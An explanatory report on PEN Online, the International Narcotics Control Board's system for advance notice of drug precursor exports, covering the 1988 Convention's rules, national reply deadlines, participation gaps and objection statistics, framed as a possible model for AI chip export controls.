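# PEN Online: advance notice of drug precursor shipments, and its use as a model for AI chip exports

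## Why exports of drug-making chemicals are notified in advance

PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online) is a web system that governments use to tell one another about planned exports of chemicals that can be made into illegal drugs. Before a shipment leaves, a regulator in the exporting country sends a description of it to a regulator in the importing country, who can investigate the buyer and object. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a treaty body in Vienna, runs the system under the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking. According to UN News (2026), it covered more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. Governments could in principle set up a similar exchange for AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models. How well this would work for chips depends on features of the chemical trade and drug law that the chip trade may not share.

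Drug-making chemicals are called precursors. The glossary of *Precursors* (2025), INCB's yearly report on them, generally defines a precursor as a starting material for making a narcotic drug, a psychotropic substance or another precursor. INCB sometimes uses the word only for the chemicals listed in the 1988 convention, whose exports are notified through PEN Online. Most of these chemicals are also used to make everyday legal goods, which the foreword to INCB's *Precursors* (2022) mentions when discussing the balance between control and free trade.

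Manufacturers use acetic anhydride, for example, to make aspirin and cellulose acetate, the material in cigarette filters. It is also a key precursor of heroin. Between November 2023 and November 2024, INCB counted 2,239 notices of planned acetic anhydride shipments, from 28 exporting countries and territories to 88 importing ones, totalling about 800 million litres. Governments reported seizing 23,695 litres in 2023, or about three litres for every 100,000 in the notified trade.

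Seizures are a poor measure of how much acetic anhydride traffickers get, so it helps to look at how much they would need. INCB estimated that turning Afghanistan's 2023 opium crop into heroin would take between 12,000 and 67,000 litres. That crop was tiny because the Taliban had banned poppy growing the year before. The 2022 crop was nearly nineteen times as large, and scaling up the higher figure gives about 1.2 million litres, still less than 0.2 per cent of a year's notified trade.

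A general ban on trading the chemical would therefore fall almost entirely on lawful buyers, and it might not hinder traffickers much. Diversion, INCB's term for the transfer of a substance from lawful to unlawful channels, can happen at a factory or in a warehouse as easily as on the way to a foreign customer. Most of the known diversion of acetic anhydride in recent years came from domestic trade, which advance notice of exports does not cover. In August 2024, a single theft in the Netherlands took 27,000 litres, more than governments reported seizing in all of 2023, although the authorities later recovered 15,000 litres.

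Seizures are larger relative to notified exports for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines and a precursor of methamphetamine. Over the same twelve months, exporting governments gave notice of almost 1,700 tons of it and 102 tons of the closely related ephedrine. Seizures of the two totalled a little over 15 tons in 2023, closer to one per cent of the notified amount. Governments still want the medicine on sale. In April 2024, New Zealand began to let pharmacists supply it without a prescription but kept its border restrictions.

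Regulators can't tell from a drum of acetic anhydride where it will end up, so they have to check the buyer. The exporting country's regulator is badly placed to do this, since all it has is an order from a foreign company and perhaps a copy of an import permit. The importing country's regulator can check whether the company exists, whether it holds a licence and whether the permit is genuine. It therefore needs to be notified of the order, and early, because holding a shipment is much easier than recovering it.

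Advance notice suits chemicals with a large lawful trade, in which a diverted order can go unnoticed, but not every chemical on the lists has such a trade. Sixteen of the 18 that came under control in December 2024 have no known lawful use and no regular trade, so a ban on them would cost honest firms nothing, and there are almost no shipments to notify. ANPP, a precursor of fentanyl, has almost no lawful trade either. Exporters' governments gave notice of two grams of it in a year, while more than 580 kilograms were seized in 2023.

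### The convention and its two tables

The 1988 Convention, in full the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, dates from 19 December 1988 and came into force on 11 November 1990 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). By November 2024, 191 states and the European Union were parties to it. Most of the Convention concerns crime, covering offences, extradition, confiscation and help with prosecutions. Article 12 deals with precursors, which are listed in Table I and Table II.

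The lists have grown. An early version, which British legislation reproduces in its schedule of the *Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*, has six chemicals in each table. The total was 22 by November 1992 and 51 after the additions of December 2024. Chemicals can also move between the tables. Acetic anhydride started in Table II, which has lighter trade rules, and is now in Table I, as INCB's *Red List* (2026) shows.

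Article 12 (United Nations, 1988) sets out how a chemical gets onto a list. A government or INCB proposes it. INCB then assesses whether traffickers use the chemical frequently and whether the resulting drug does enough harm to justify international action. It must consider the importance and variety of the chemical's lawful uses, and how easily lawful users and traffickers could switch to something else. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of governments, decides by a two-thirds majority. It has to accept INCB's assessment on scientific matters but may weigh other factors. Control takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General has told governments of the decision. For the latest additions, more than eight months passed between the Commission's vote in March 2024 and legal effect in December.

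The test for listing a chemical is the same for both tables, and article 12 does not specify how to choose between them. The choice matters because the treaty requires advance notice only for chemicals in Table I.

Each government is expected to carry out these rules through a competent national authority, INCB's term for an office named to regulate precursors and to send or answer notices. In 2024, INCB had no information about such an office for 13 countries, while some others had three or more with overlapping or unclear duties. In both situations, a notice may not reach anyone who feels responsible for it, and INCB believes traffickers can take advantage of this.

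### What governments owe one another under article 12

Paragraph 9 of article 12 of the United Nations convention requires every party to monitor international trade in the chemicals listed in both tables, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Each government must maintain a monitoring system in close cooperation with manufacturers and traders, who are to report suspicious orders. It must ensure that shipping documents state the chemical, the quantity, the exporter and the importer, and that these documents remain available for at least two years. It must provide for seizing a chemical when there is enough evidence that it is meant for illegal drug manufacture. If it has reason to believe that a shipment is going to an illegal laboratory, it must warn the other governments concerned as soon as possible.

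That warning depends on suspicion. The notice in paragraph 10(a) covers routine shipments as well, including those about which nobody has any doubts. Once an interested party has made a request to the UN Secretary-General, every party from whose territory a Table I chemical is about to leave must make sure that its own authorities first send the importing country's authorities the following:

- who is exporting and who is importing, with addresses, and the consignee (the person who will receive the goods) if known;
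- which Table I chemical it is;
- how much of it;
- where the shipment should enter the country, and when it should set off;
- anything else on which the two governments have agreed.

Paragraph 10(a) requires an exporting government to give advance notice only if the importing government has asked for it, though the exporting government is free to give notice anyway. A single request is enough. On a model form from the Organization of American States, *Notification under Article 12, Paragraph 10(a)*, a government lists chemicals, requests advance notice of "any exportation" of them, and asks the Secretary-General to pass the request on to all other states.

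The notice gives a foreign government the names of an exporter's customers and the size of their orders, which companies may well regard as sensitive. Under paragraph 11, the sending government can require the receiving government to keep trade and business secrets confidential.

Paragraph 10(a) gives the importing government a right to be told about a shipment, but not a right to veto it. The information must arrive "prior to such export", but the treaty does not say how long before, so on a literal reading an hour would be enough. The exporting government does not have to wait for a reply, or stop the shipment if the importing government objects. Deadlines for replying come from the practice of exporting governments, and the force of an objection depends on the two countries' own laws. The exporter's regulator may refuse to release the goods, and the importer's may refuse to let them in.

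Medicines are another gap in the notice rule, because paragraph 14 exempts pharmaceutical preparations from all of article 12. The rule therefore covers pseudoephedrine powder but not pseudoephedrine tablets. INCB has urged governments to treat the two alike, and some send notices for tablets, though not systematically. The exemption matters, since authorities seized nearly 1.8 tons of pseudoephedrine preparations in 2023, the most in six years.

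### How requests came to cover Table II

The OAS form follows the treaty closely and covers only Table I chemicals, while the forms INCB now supplies cover both tables. In 2024, Morocco, Somalia and Viet Nam joined more than a hundred other governments that had requested advance notice. Their three requests covered every chemical in Table I and Table II.

The legal basis for the wider request is weaker. Paragraph 10(b) allows a party to adopt stricter controls than the paragraph itself lays down, and article 24 allows much the same for the convention as a whole, but neither requires it. An exporting government that sends notices for acetone, a common solvent in Table II, is choosing to go further than paragraph 10(a), which does not appear to oblige other governments to do the same. In its 2024 report, however, INCB reminds exporting countries that they are obliged to notify any government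 that has officially requested it, and does not distinguish there between the tables. The treaty plainly supports this for Table I, but for Table II the obligation seems to rest on shared practice and any requirements in exporting countries' own laws.

Somalia's request also stretches the text, because paragraph 10(a) refers to a request by an interested "Party" and Somalia had not yet joined the convention in 2024. INCB counted the request anyway. Governments and INCB have apparently found it more useful to include more countries than to follow the wording strictly.

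### From fax machines to PEN Online

The OAS form also shows part of how the older system worked. A government filled it in, had it signed and sent it through its diplomatic mission to the United Nations. The form gave the postal address, telephone number, fax number and e-mail address of the office that wanted to receive notices, and exporting countries then wrote to that office directly. Because each notice passed between two regulators, a third government could not easily see that the same unknown company was placing orders in several countries at once. Governments had already begun to track individual shipments more closely in international operations between 1999 and 2001, before they had a common web system.

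INCB dates the launch of PEN Online to March 2006, while a page of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives 2005. It replaced letters and faxes with a shared platform where the exporting authority enters a shipment's details and the importing authority can see them and respond in real time. Only competent national authorities have access, as INCB stressed in a 2025 presentation. A chemical company therefore deals with its own regulator and does not send or answer notices itself. PEN Online Light, a voluntary counterpart for chemicals outside the two tables, followed in October 2022.

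The web system made notification faster and created a common record that INCB can also read, but it did not change the law. Paragraph 10(a) does not prescribe a channel, so a government that sent the required details by fax would still meet the treaty's requirement.

### What INCB can and cannot do

Through PEN Online, one government notifies another of a planned shipment, which does not need INCB's permission. INCB can see the notices, however, and compare them with estimates that many governments give it of their annual legitimate requirement, the amount of a precursor that their country lawfully needs to import in a year. When planned shipments to several countries came close to or exceeded these estimates, INCB asked the authorities there for an explanation. Early in 2024 it also inquired about a planned shipment of half a ton each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from France to Libya,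 because the quantities were large and the companies at both ends appeared to be new to the trade.

Article 22 of the convention sets out INCB's formal powers over governments. If INCB has reason to believe that a party is failing to meet the convention's aims, it may invite that party to supply information and then call on it, at first in confidence, to correct the failure. If the party does not act, INCB may alert the other parties, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs and the UN's Economic and Social Council. Any report it publishes must include the government's own view if the government requests this. These decisions need the support of two-thirds of the board's whole membership. None of the steps allows INCB to hold a consignment, cancel a permit or overrule a regulator, so a shipment that INCB doubts can still go ahead if the exporting and importing governments are both satisfied with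 it.

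## The procedure and the time an importing government has to answer

INCB cannot hold a shipment, so the outcome depends on the exporting and importing authorities. How much the importing authority can do depends largely on how many days it has to answer and what happens if it does not.

### One shipment from order to departure

Suppose a wholesaler in an EU country has an order for 400 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from an importer outside the EU and wants to ship it on Thursday 1 October 2026. The rules for this shipment come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2025), the current consolidated version of a 2004 law.

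Pseudoephedrine is in the regulation's category 1, so the wholesaler needs a licence before it can export any. Before granting one, the national authority considers the company's competence and integrity, including any record of serious offences. It has 60 working days to decide on a new licence and 30 on a renewal, according to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A licensed company must also report unusual orders to the authority at once, so the seller makes the first check on a buyer.

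On Monday 7 September the wholesaler applies for an export authorisation. It names itself, the importer, anyone else involved in the shipment and the "ultimate consignee". It also gives the chemical, the weight, the expected date of dispatch, the means of transport, and the points of exit and entry. Under the regulation's definitions, the ultimate consignee may be someone other than the end user. Here it is a warehouse, and the application does not mention the factory that will turn the powder into cold medicine.

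The exporting authority spends two days checking what it can from its own country. It must refuse an application that is incomplete or that it has reasonable grounds to think is false. On Wednesday 9 September it enters the shipment in PEN Online and asks for a reply by 30 September. An EU authority must pass on all the details that the regulation requires in an application, which is more than the convention requires. It must also require the foreign authority to keep any trade secrets confidential.

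An official at the importing authority opens the notice on Monday 14 September. The official can look up the importer's licence and past purchases, and find out which factory the powder is for and how much medicine it makes. The official also finds that the import permit covers only 250 kilograms. The exporting authority had no way of knowing this, because EU applicants have to attach a copy of the import permit only if the EU has an agreement with the importing country that requires it, and in this case there is no such agreement.

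On Friday 18 September the importing authority objects and gives its reason. The importer explains that an employee copied the quantity from an old order, and an inspector who visits the factory finds nothing wrong. The wholesaler applies again, for 250 kilograms. The exporting authority sends a new notice on Tuesday 22 September, and the importing authority accepts it two days later. The regulation does not explicitly end the waiting period when a favourable reply arrives, but there would be little point in waiting longer. The exporting authority issues the authorisation, which is valid for up to six months and must accompany the goods. The shipment leaves on 1 October as planned.

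UNODC describes PEN Online as a way to check, suspend or stop suspicious shipments. In the example, the two authorities suspended a shipment and then released a smaller one. INCB uses the term "stopped shipment" only for goods that a government withholds permanently, whether for suspected diversion or administrative problems. If the inspector had found an empty building at the factory's address and the deal had ended there, the order would have been a stopped shipment.

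### How many days the importing government gets

The convention sets no deadline for replies, so the exporting authority sets one. Some exporting countries also require the company to notify its own government a certain number of days, such as 15, before the goods leave. The importing government has less time than that to answer, because the exporting government must first read the papers and send the notice.

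Article 11 of the EU regulation gives the country of destination 15 working days to reply. The rule covers every export in category 1 and in category 4, which consists of medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. The EU therefore sends notices for pseudoephedrine tablets, although the convention exempts them. For categories 2 and 3, which include acetic anhydride and the common solvents, EU authorities send notices only for certain countries of destination. They can also use a simplified procedure if they are satisfied there is no risk of diversion.

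In the United States, section 971 of title 21 of the US Code requires an exporter of a listed chemical to notify the Attorney General, in practice the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), at least 15 days before the transaction. These are calendar days, and the section does not reserve any of them for the foreign government to answer. Sales to a regular customer can be exempt from the 15-day requirement, but the company still notifies the DEA at the time of export. The US government can withdraw this exemption for all exports of a chemical to a particular country, for example where a treaty requires advance notice.

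Australian exporters have the shortest deadline. The Office of Drug Control tells companies on its *Pre-export notification* page to submit the notice at least five working days before the planned export. The form they fill in, *Pre-export notification (PEN) for a precursor substance* (2026), gives the same deadline. An Australian export licence normally lasts three years, but the office wants a notice for each consignment. It then notifies the importing country, but its page on notifications gives no deadline for that country's reply.

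The table shows how these rules apply to goods that leave on Thursday 1 October 2026, if the company files as late as it can, its government sends the notice abroad the same day, and there are no public holidays.

| Exporting from | Last day for the company to file | Full working days for the importing government | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 September | 15 | Reply period in the regulation |
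| United States | 16 September | 10 | What remains of the company's 15 days |
| Australia | 24 September | 4 | What remains of the company's five working days |

The American and Australian figures fall by a day for each day the exporting authority takes to forward the notice. They rise if the company files early, and the authority may also be willing to hold the goods longer. The importing government can rely only on the EU figure.

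Even under the EU rule, the exporting authority's deadline can fall before the importing government's. The authority must decide within 15 working days of the date on which it considers the application complete. For the wholesaler's first application, this period would end on Monday 28 September, two working days before the importing government's deadline. The regulation extends the authority's deadline only if the authority has to make further enquiries about an import permit that an agreement requires. On a literal reading, the two periods are compatible only if the authority sends the notice on the day the file is complete. An authority can probably avoid the conflict by not treating a file as complete until it is ready to send the notice.

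INCB does not appear to publish how long importing authorities take to reply, though its report for 2024 gives the number of notices that governments sent and objected to, and INCB also gives the share they viewed. Without reply times, it is hard to judge whether 15 working days is generous or too short. Looking up a licence might take an hour, while visiting a factory in another province might take a week or two. PEN Online works in real time and presumably records when each message arrives, so INCB could probably calculate how many objections come after the exporting country's deadline. That number would be more useful than an average reply time, because the goods may already have left when a late objection arrives.

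### What happens when nobody replies

Under the EU rule, the exporting authority may treat silence as consent and authorise the export once the 15 working days have passed without a warning from the importing country. It can instead write to the importing country again, and it must refuse the export if it has reasonable grounds of its own to suspect that the chemical is meant for illegal drug manufacture.

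US law similarly lets a company that has filed a declaration export once the notice period ends, unless the DEA has ordered a suspension. The statute does not require the importing government to reply first. In Australia, the absence of a reply period suggests that a licensed company that has filed in time can ship if nobody has objected, although the Office of Drug Control's page on notifications does not say so outright.

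An exporting authority that gets no reply cannot tell from this alone whether the importing authority checked the buyer and found nothing wrong or did not open the notice. By July 2025, INCB had counted about 500,000 notices since the launch of PEN Online, and authorities had viewed 85 per cent of them. Even an authority that reads its notices need not answer them all, since INCB asks importing governments to respond "in a timely manner, where necessary". Getting no reply about an ordinary shipment is therefore normal, which makes neglect harder to notice.

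The opposite rule would be to hold every shipment until the importing government approves it. If nobody read a notice, the shipment would be held, even if the order was lawful. This would heavily burden countries with weak administrations, including those for which INCB knows of no precursor office. Their factories and hospitals would wait for chemicals because nobody was there to answer, and exporters would have an incentive to sell elsewhere. But treating silence as consent also protects these countries least, and a trafficker who can choose where to place an order has a reason to choose one of them.

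Governments can apply different rules to different trade. Article 17 of the EU regulation covers agreements under which the EU authorises an export only if the importing country has issued an import permit, so the export cannot go ahead if that country does not reply. EU authorities must also satisfy themselves that the permit is genuine, if necessary by asking the authority that issued it. China similarly requires a non-objection letter before it allows exports of certain chemicals to certain destinations.

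Requiring a positive answer seems most reasonable for chemicals like pseudoephedrine, which have fewer shipments to check and for which a single diverted consignment matters more. It would be harder to justify for a solvent that thousands of factories use. The EU regulation already makes a similar distinction by requiring notices for all exports of the most sensitive chemicals but only some exports of common ones. In the preamble, the Council of the European Union explains that it aimed to concentrate controls on the most sensitive precursors and spare companies needless paperwork for high-volume ones.

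### The legal effect of an objection

The convention leaves national law to determine the effect of an objection. In the EU, article 11 of the Council regulation provides for a reply warning that the export "might be intended for the illicit manufacture" of drugs. A credible warning would normally give the authority reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the regulation then requires it to refuse to authorise the export. If it has already authorised the export, it can suspend or revoke the authorisation. Article 26 also requires member states to stop chemicals from leaving if they reasonably suspect that the chemicals are going to illegal drug makers. Officials must detain goods for as long as they need to identify them or to check that the company has followed the rules.

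Many objections are less serious. INCB found that most of those in its 2024 reporting year were administrative, such as the permit for the wrong quantity in the example. An EU authority could refuse the original 400-kilogram order if it concluded that a detail in the application was wrong. It would also have to refuse if an agreement between the EU and the importing country required an import permit and there was none. But no ground for refusal in article 15 clearly covers an objection made only because the importing government wants a local company to have the business. The exporting authority could still hold the goods out of courtesy, but the wholesaler could fairly argue that it was entitled to its authorisation.

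The US statute also uses suspicion of diversion as the test, allowing the Attorney General to suspend an export on the ground that the chemical may end up in illegal drug manufacture. Once the company has written notice, it may not ship, though it can ask for a hearing. A foreign government's objection would be evidence for a suspension order, but the order would still be needed. The Australian Office of Drug Control says an importing country can verify the import, seek more information or "request that the shipment be stopped". The word "request" suggests that the final decision remains with Australian officials.

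If an objection arrives too late to stop the export, the importing government can still refuse to let the goods in. If the importing authority in the example had discovered the problem on 5 October, four days after the pseudoephedrine left, a ship might still have needed another two weeks to arrive, giving customs officers time to prepare. Goods sent by air would probably have been in the importer's warehouse already. Refusing entry also works only if the shipment goes where its papers say, so it doesn't prevent someone from removing the goods on the way.

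An objection also has to reach the person who can act on it. French authorities once released a shipment before they had read the objection. So besides giving importing governments 15 working days to respond, the procedure needs someone on the exporting side to check PEN Online immediately before each shipment leaves.

### Checking the quantity against a country's needs

An importer may be real and hold a valid licence but still order more of a chemical than it can use. To help regulators notice this, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs asked governments to give INCB estimates of their annual legitimate requirements for four precursors of amphetamine-type drugs (ephedrine, pseudoephedrine, P-2-P and 3,4-MDP-2-P) and, to the extent that governments can estimate these, for preparations containing them. INCB calls the figures a yardstick for exporting countries.

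Suppose the importing country in the example has estimated that it needs 1,000 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, and other notices this year already add up to 700. The original order of 400 kilograms would have brought the total to 1,100, which is a reason to ask questions even without the mistake over the permit. The corrected order brings it to 950, just under the estimate.

The answer depends on which countries' notices the regulator counts. If 300 of the earlier 700 kilograms came from the wholesaler's own country and 400 from elsewhere, an exporting authority that counted only its own country's sales would get 700 kilograms for the year, including the original order, and see nothing unusual. The importing authority receives notices from every exporting country, and INCB can see them too, so both can calculate the full 1,100 kilograms. That total includes planned shipments that never leave,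 so exceeding the estimate does not prove that anything is wrong.

By November 2024, INCB had 910 estimates from 185 governments, up from 157 governments in 2014. Only 84 countries and territories had updated or reconfirmed an estimate since INCB's previous report, and more than 45 had estimates that were over ten years old. Under the instructions in *Form D*, INCB's annual questionnaire on precursors, an estimate stays valid until INCB receives a new one. A shipment in 2026 can therefore be checked against a figure from 2013, even if the country has since opened or closed a large medicine factory.

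An estimate that is too low leads to needless questions about lawful orders, but one that is too high is more dangerous because a diverted shipment can fit under it unnoticed. INCB found that several countries' stated requirements were far above what they imported or what other governments had notified to them. Governments rely partly on companies for figures on their needs, and a company may overstate its needs to be on the safe side or for worse reasons, so INCB advises governments to treat these figures with caution. It has also invited governments to explain how they make their estimates, and it offers a guide to making them that it wrote with the World Health Organization.

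There is no such estimate for most of the 51 chemicals in the convention's two tables, including acetic anhydride. For these, INCB relies on broader, confidential data on lawful trade, uses and needs that governments supply voluntarily. By November 2024, 95 governments had reported uses of or requirements for at least one chemical. A regulator without an estimate can still compare an order with the buyer's earlier purchases, but this is of little help when the buyer is new.

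### The European Commission's proposal for a new regulation

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single law to replace Regulation 111/2005 and the separate regulation on precursor trade within the EU. According to the WTO's *Notification* (2026), the law would provide the legal basis for a central electronic system to handle all the formalities the law requires. It would also create a category for designer precursors, which are close chemical relatives of controlled precursors with no known lawful use outside research and innovation. Anyone trading in or using them would need to give prior notice or hold a licence, depending on the quantity and purpose.

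A central system could save time before a notice leaves the EU. In the example, the exporting authority took two days to check the application and enter it in PEN Online, and software could do some of that work immediately. The system would save the importing authority little time, because that authority would still have to find out whether the buyer is genuine.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) records that the Commission's own reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, asked for a clearer account of the planned computer system and its costs. The board also asked for the basis of an estimate that precursors would become 60 per cent less available to illegal drug makers. In response, the Commission explained its method in more detail and gave the estimate's limitations more prominence. Its consultation included 78 interviews, but only 81 companies completed the survey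 for businesses, while another 759 respondents opened it without finishing. Given the board's request for better evidence, the 60 per cent figure is best read as a rough projection that should not carry much weight.

The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. When the EU notified the World Trade Organization of the proposal in February 2026, it gave no expected date of adoption and allowed comments until 21 May. The law would enter into force 20 days after publication but would not apply for at least two more years. Even if the EU had adopted it as soon as the comment period ended, the present rule of 15 working days would remain until the middle of 2028.

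## What the system's records show about participation and objections

A government gets little benefit from the reply period of 15 working days if it has no PEN Online account or doesn't open its notices. INCB's published figures on how many governments take part and how often they object to shipments give some idea of how the procedure works in practice.

The volume of notices has been fairly steady in recent years. Exporting governments sent about 34,400 in the year to 1 November 2024, which INCB describes as a slight increase on the year before. *UN drug alert stops shipment*, a UN News article (Mishra, 2026), gives a total of over 34,000 planned shipments for 2025. In July 2025 INCB put the normal range at 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year. The half a million notices sent since March 2006 average only about 26,000 a year, so governments must have sent fewer in the early years.

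These totals measure paperwork better than they measure trade, because a notice for a few grams counts the same as one for a tanker load. The 2,239 acetic anhydride notices in 2023–24 covered an average of about 357,000 litres each but made up only one in 15 of all notices. The total can rise because trade has grown, more governments have asked for notices or exporters have split their orders, so a higher total is not a sign of better control.

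### Four counts of participants

INCB has several counts of participating governments, and it is easy to confuse them. The table gives the figures for 1 November 2024.

| Group | Number | Practical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| States that are parties to the 1988 Convention | 191 | Article 12 binds them |
| Governments that have requested notices | 122 | Exporting parties must notify them of the chemicals that the treaty rule covers |
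| Countries and territories with access to PEN Online | 169 | Their regulators can send and read notices on the system |
| Countries and territories that use it regularly | 145 | Their regulators routinely send notices or respond to them |

Participation has grown slowly. South Sudan became the 191st party in January 2024. Requests rose by three that year, apparently from 119. The number of countries and territories with access was 169 in both INCB's 2023 and 2024 reports and had reached 170 by July 2025.

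The groups overlap, but none falls entirely within another. Somalia has requested notices without being a party, and some accounts belong to territories that are not parties in their own right. Some of the 122 requests cover every chemical in both tables, while others cover only Table I or selected chemicals.

Since Somalia is one of the 122, at least 70 parties had made no request by November 2024, and paragraph 10(a) does not entitle them to advance notice without one. In March 2026, the United States told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs that it was concerned that so few countries had asked for notices, according to observers' notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). The American delegation accepted that asking is voluntary but said that the missing requests leave gaps in the monitoring of chemical trade.

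A government needs to do little more than fill in a form to request notices, but INCB then expects it to view them regularly and respond where necessary. A country with two or three officials handling all its medicines and chemicals might reasonably hesitate, although it would still be better off reading notices late than not receiving them.

INCB says in one passage that the 145 regular users use PEN Online "nearly daily", which is probably an overstatement. With 250 working days in a year, 34,400 notices come to about 138 a day. Each notice has one sender and one recipient, so the 145 countries average just under two notices a day each. The large chemical traders must account for most of these, so many of the 145 probably handle a few notices a week or fewer, though their officials can also log in on days when nothing new has arrived.

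Only 65 countries and territories sent notices in the year to November 2024. Even if all of them are regular users, at least 80 other regular users only receive notices. Most participants therefore use PEN Online only to learn about other countries' exports.

### Where "more than 190 countries" and "28,000 shipments" come from

Mishra writes that "more than 190 countries and territories" cooperated through the platform in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with INCB's figure of 170 in July of that year. Only one country or territory had gained access since the previous November, so it would have been surprising for another 20 or more to gain it in the remaining five months.

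The larger number may include every country that appears in a notice, even if only as the destination. A country without an account can still import chemicals, and the exporting government may still record the shipment. Somebody may also have used the number of parties to the convention (191), or added the users of PEN Online Light to those of the main system. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the press release for the same INCB annual report, doesn't give a number of countries for PEN Online. It mentions "nearly 200" governments, territories and partner organisations in connection with GRIDS, a different INCB programme that deals with dangerous substances outside the drug conventions.

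The first explanation seems the most natural reading of "countries and territories", but INCB's published counts don't confirm it. 170 is the safer figure for the number of governments that can read a notice on the system.

The other puzzle is that two INCB figures for 2024 differ. INCB says PEN Online monitored nearly 28,000 shipments that year, amounting to 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of chemicals, but its precursors report counts 34,400 notices from November 2023 to November 2024. The gap of about 6,400 may arise because the figures cover different periods. The smaller total also appears in a summary that a library catalogue lists under International Drug Policy Consortium (2025) and dates to January 2025, which would have left little time to include the last weeks of 2024. If that total covered only January to the end of October, one would expect it to be about ten-twelfths of 34,400,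 or 28,700, which is close to the published number.

The number of notices can also differ from the number of shipments. In the pseudoephedrine example, the wholesaler's order produced two notices but only one shipment. If INCB left out cancelled orders and duplicates like this one when it counted shipments, that would lower the total too. The notices for 2024 and 2025 suggest that monitored trade hardly grew, so either way it would be a mistake to conclude from the shipment figures, 28,000 in 2024 and 34,000 in 2025, that it grew by a fifth.

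### Gaps in Africa and Oceania

In its 2024 report, INCB names 32 countries in Africa and ten in Oceania among the governments that have yet to request notices. Its percentages imply that it counts 54 countries in Africa and 16 in Oceania. In a separate list, it urges 13 countries in Africa and eight in Oceania to register for PEN Online and use it.

Botswana, Rwanda and about 20 others are on the first list but not the second, so they seem to have accounts without having asked for notices. Their regulators can read any notices that exporting governments choose to send, but cannot count on receiving them. Tonga is only on the second list. It appears to have asked for notices that it cannot read on the system, so an exporting government would have to send them by e-mail or fax.

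Of the 13 countries for which INCB lacks information about a precursor authority, seven are in Africa and four are in Oceania. The other two are San Marino and the State of Palestine. Four of the 13 (the Comoros, Liberia, Nauru and Somalia) each have a competent authority but have not specified what it is responsible for. Since 2024, INCB has expected exporting governments to notify Somalia of precursor shipments, even though its authority has no clearly stated responsibility for precursors.

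The Comoros, Liberia, Mauritania, Mozambique and Palau have made no request, are on the list of countries that INCB wants to register, and have no authority that INCB can identify as responsible for precursors. The exporting authority's checks may be the only ones made before a shipment leaves for one of these countries. Still, Mauritania and Mozambique returned INCB's annual questionnaire for 2023, so some office in each country evidently deals with precursors sometimes.

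INCB says that low accession to the convention in Africa and Oceania makes these regions vulnerable to trafficking. That is plausible, but a country's lack of a PEN Online account is not evidence of diversion. Many of these countries probably import only small amounts of precursors, and an alert exporting authority could notice a large order to a country with almost no chemical industry.

The training INCB and UNODC offered in the 2024 reporting year did not match the gap very well. They taught 20 officials from eight countries, all in East and South-East Asia or Oceania, to use the two notification systems. Lack of money may be one reason for the small numbers. CND Blog records that in March 2026 INCB told the Commission that a liquidity crisis had kept it from printing its latest precursors report, and that the EU warned that the board's finances were putting its mandates at risk.

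### Notices that nobody opens

By July 2025, 85 per cent of all notices sent since the launch had been viewed on the system, and about 75,000 had not. If the same rate held in the year to November 2024, about 5,200 notices from that year went unopened. This estimate is rough because the 85 per cent is a 19-year average and the recent rate may differ.

INCB is mostly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities check their notices irregularly or not at all. It commends registered governments in the other four regions, including Oceania, for actively using the system. This praise does not cover the Pacific states listed as absent, because they have not registered. Australia and New Zealand presumably receive most of Oceania's notices, so readers could learn little about Palau or Vanuatu from a figure for the whole region.

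The viewing rate only partly distinguishes neglect from silent approval, because an official may open a notice after the shipment has left or without looking up the buyer. An official clearing a backlog could raise the rate to 100 per cent without stopping any shipments.

An explicit acceptance would be better evidence because it records an official's decision. INCB's account of PEN Online for 2024 counts views and objections but not acceptances, though the numbers probably exist, since importing authorities can respond to notices in the system. Even an acceptance would not prove that anyone visited the factory or verified the permit, but the data would clearly distinguish a country that accepted most of its notices within a few days from one that opened them all without responding.

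### Trade that does not appear in the notices

A chemical can cross a national border without a pre-export notice if both countries belong to a common market, because trade inside such a market does not count as international. The EU regulation with the 15-day reply period covers only trade with countries outside the EU. The German authority has to notify Switzerland when a German company sells pseudoephedrine to a Swiss buyer, but it sends Poland no pre-export notice when the buyer is in Poland, because the EU's internal rules apply instead.

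There is some sense in not requiring notices for sales within the EU, because the member states share much of their precursor law and a notice with a waiting period for each sale would undo part of the purpose of a common market. But regulators lose information as a result. If a Polish company buys 300 kilograms from outside the EU and 900 kilograms from Germany, PEN Online will record only the first purchase, and anyone who relies on it will think the company's orders are a quarter of their true size. Polish officials may know about both purchases from their own licensing records, but an exporting authority in India would have no such records.

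The published totals therefore understate cross-border trade in precursors, though they don't show by how much. INCB believes that ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that France had notified for export to Libya ended up in unlawful channels inside the EU. There was a notice only because the papers gave a destination outside the EU, and a sale within the EU would not have produced one.

INCB has tried to look beyond the notices. For three months from October 2024, its Operation Pseudonym examined trade in ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, including medicines, with 60 countries and territories taking part. The operation also covered domestic trade where possible. INCB's report for 2023 also mentions an effort to warn governments that traffickers may divert chemicals through free trade zones.

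The limits of the treaty tables leave out more still. In the year to November 2024, governments used a separate INCB system to share information on more than 500 incidents such as seizures and suspicious shipments. These involved 147 different substances, of which only 18 were in Table I or Table II. Participation in PEN Online could be perfect and most of the substances in those incidents would still fall outside it. (The comparison is of kinds of chemical, not of quantities, so it does not mean that the other 129 made most of the drugs.)

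### What an objection rate measures

Importing governments objected to about 2,750 of the 34,400 notices that exporters sent in the year to November 2024. That is 8 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before. INCB describes the previous year's total number of notices as only slightly lower, so 5 per cent of it would be about 1,700. Both counts of objections are approximate because INCB rounds the percentages, but rounding cannot explain an increase of around a thousand.

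The count for 2024 is probably a little low. INCB took it on the last day of the reporting period, when importing authorities could still object to notices from the previous few weeks. If it used the same method a year earlier, the comparison between the two years should be fair.

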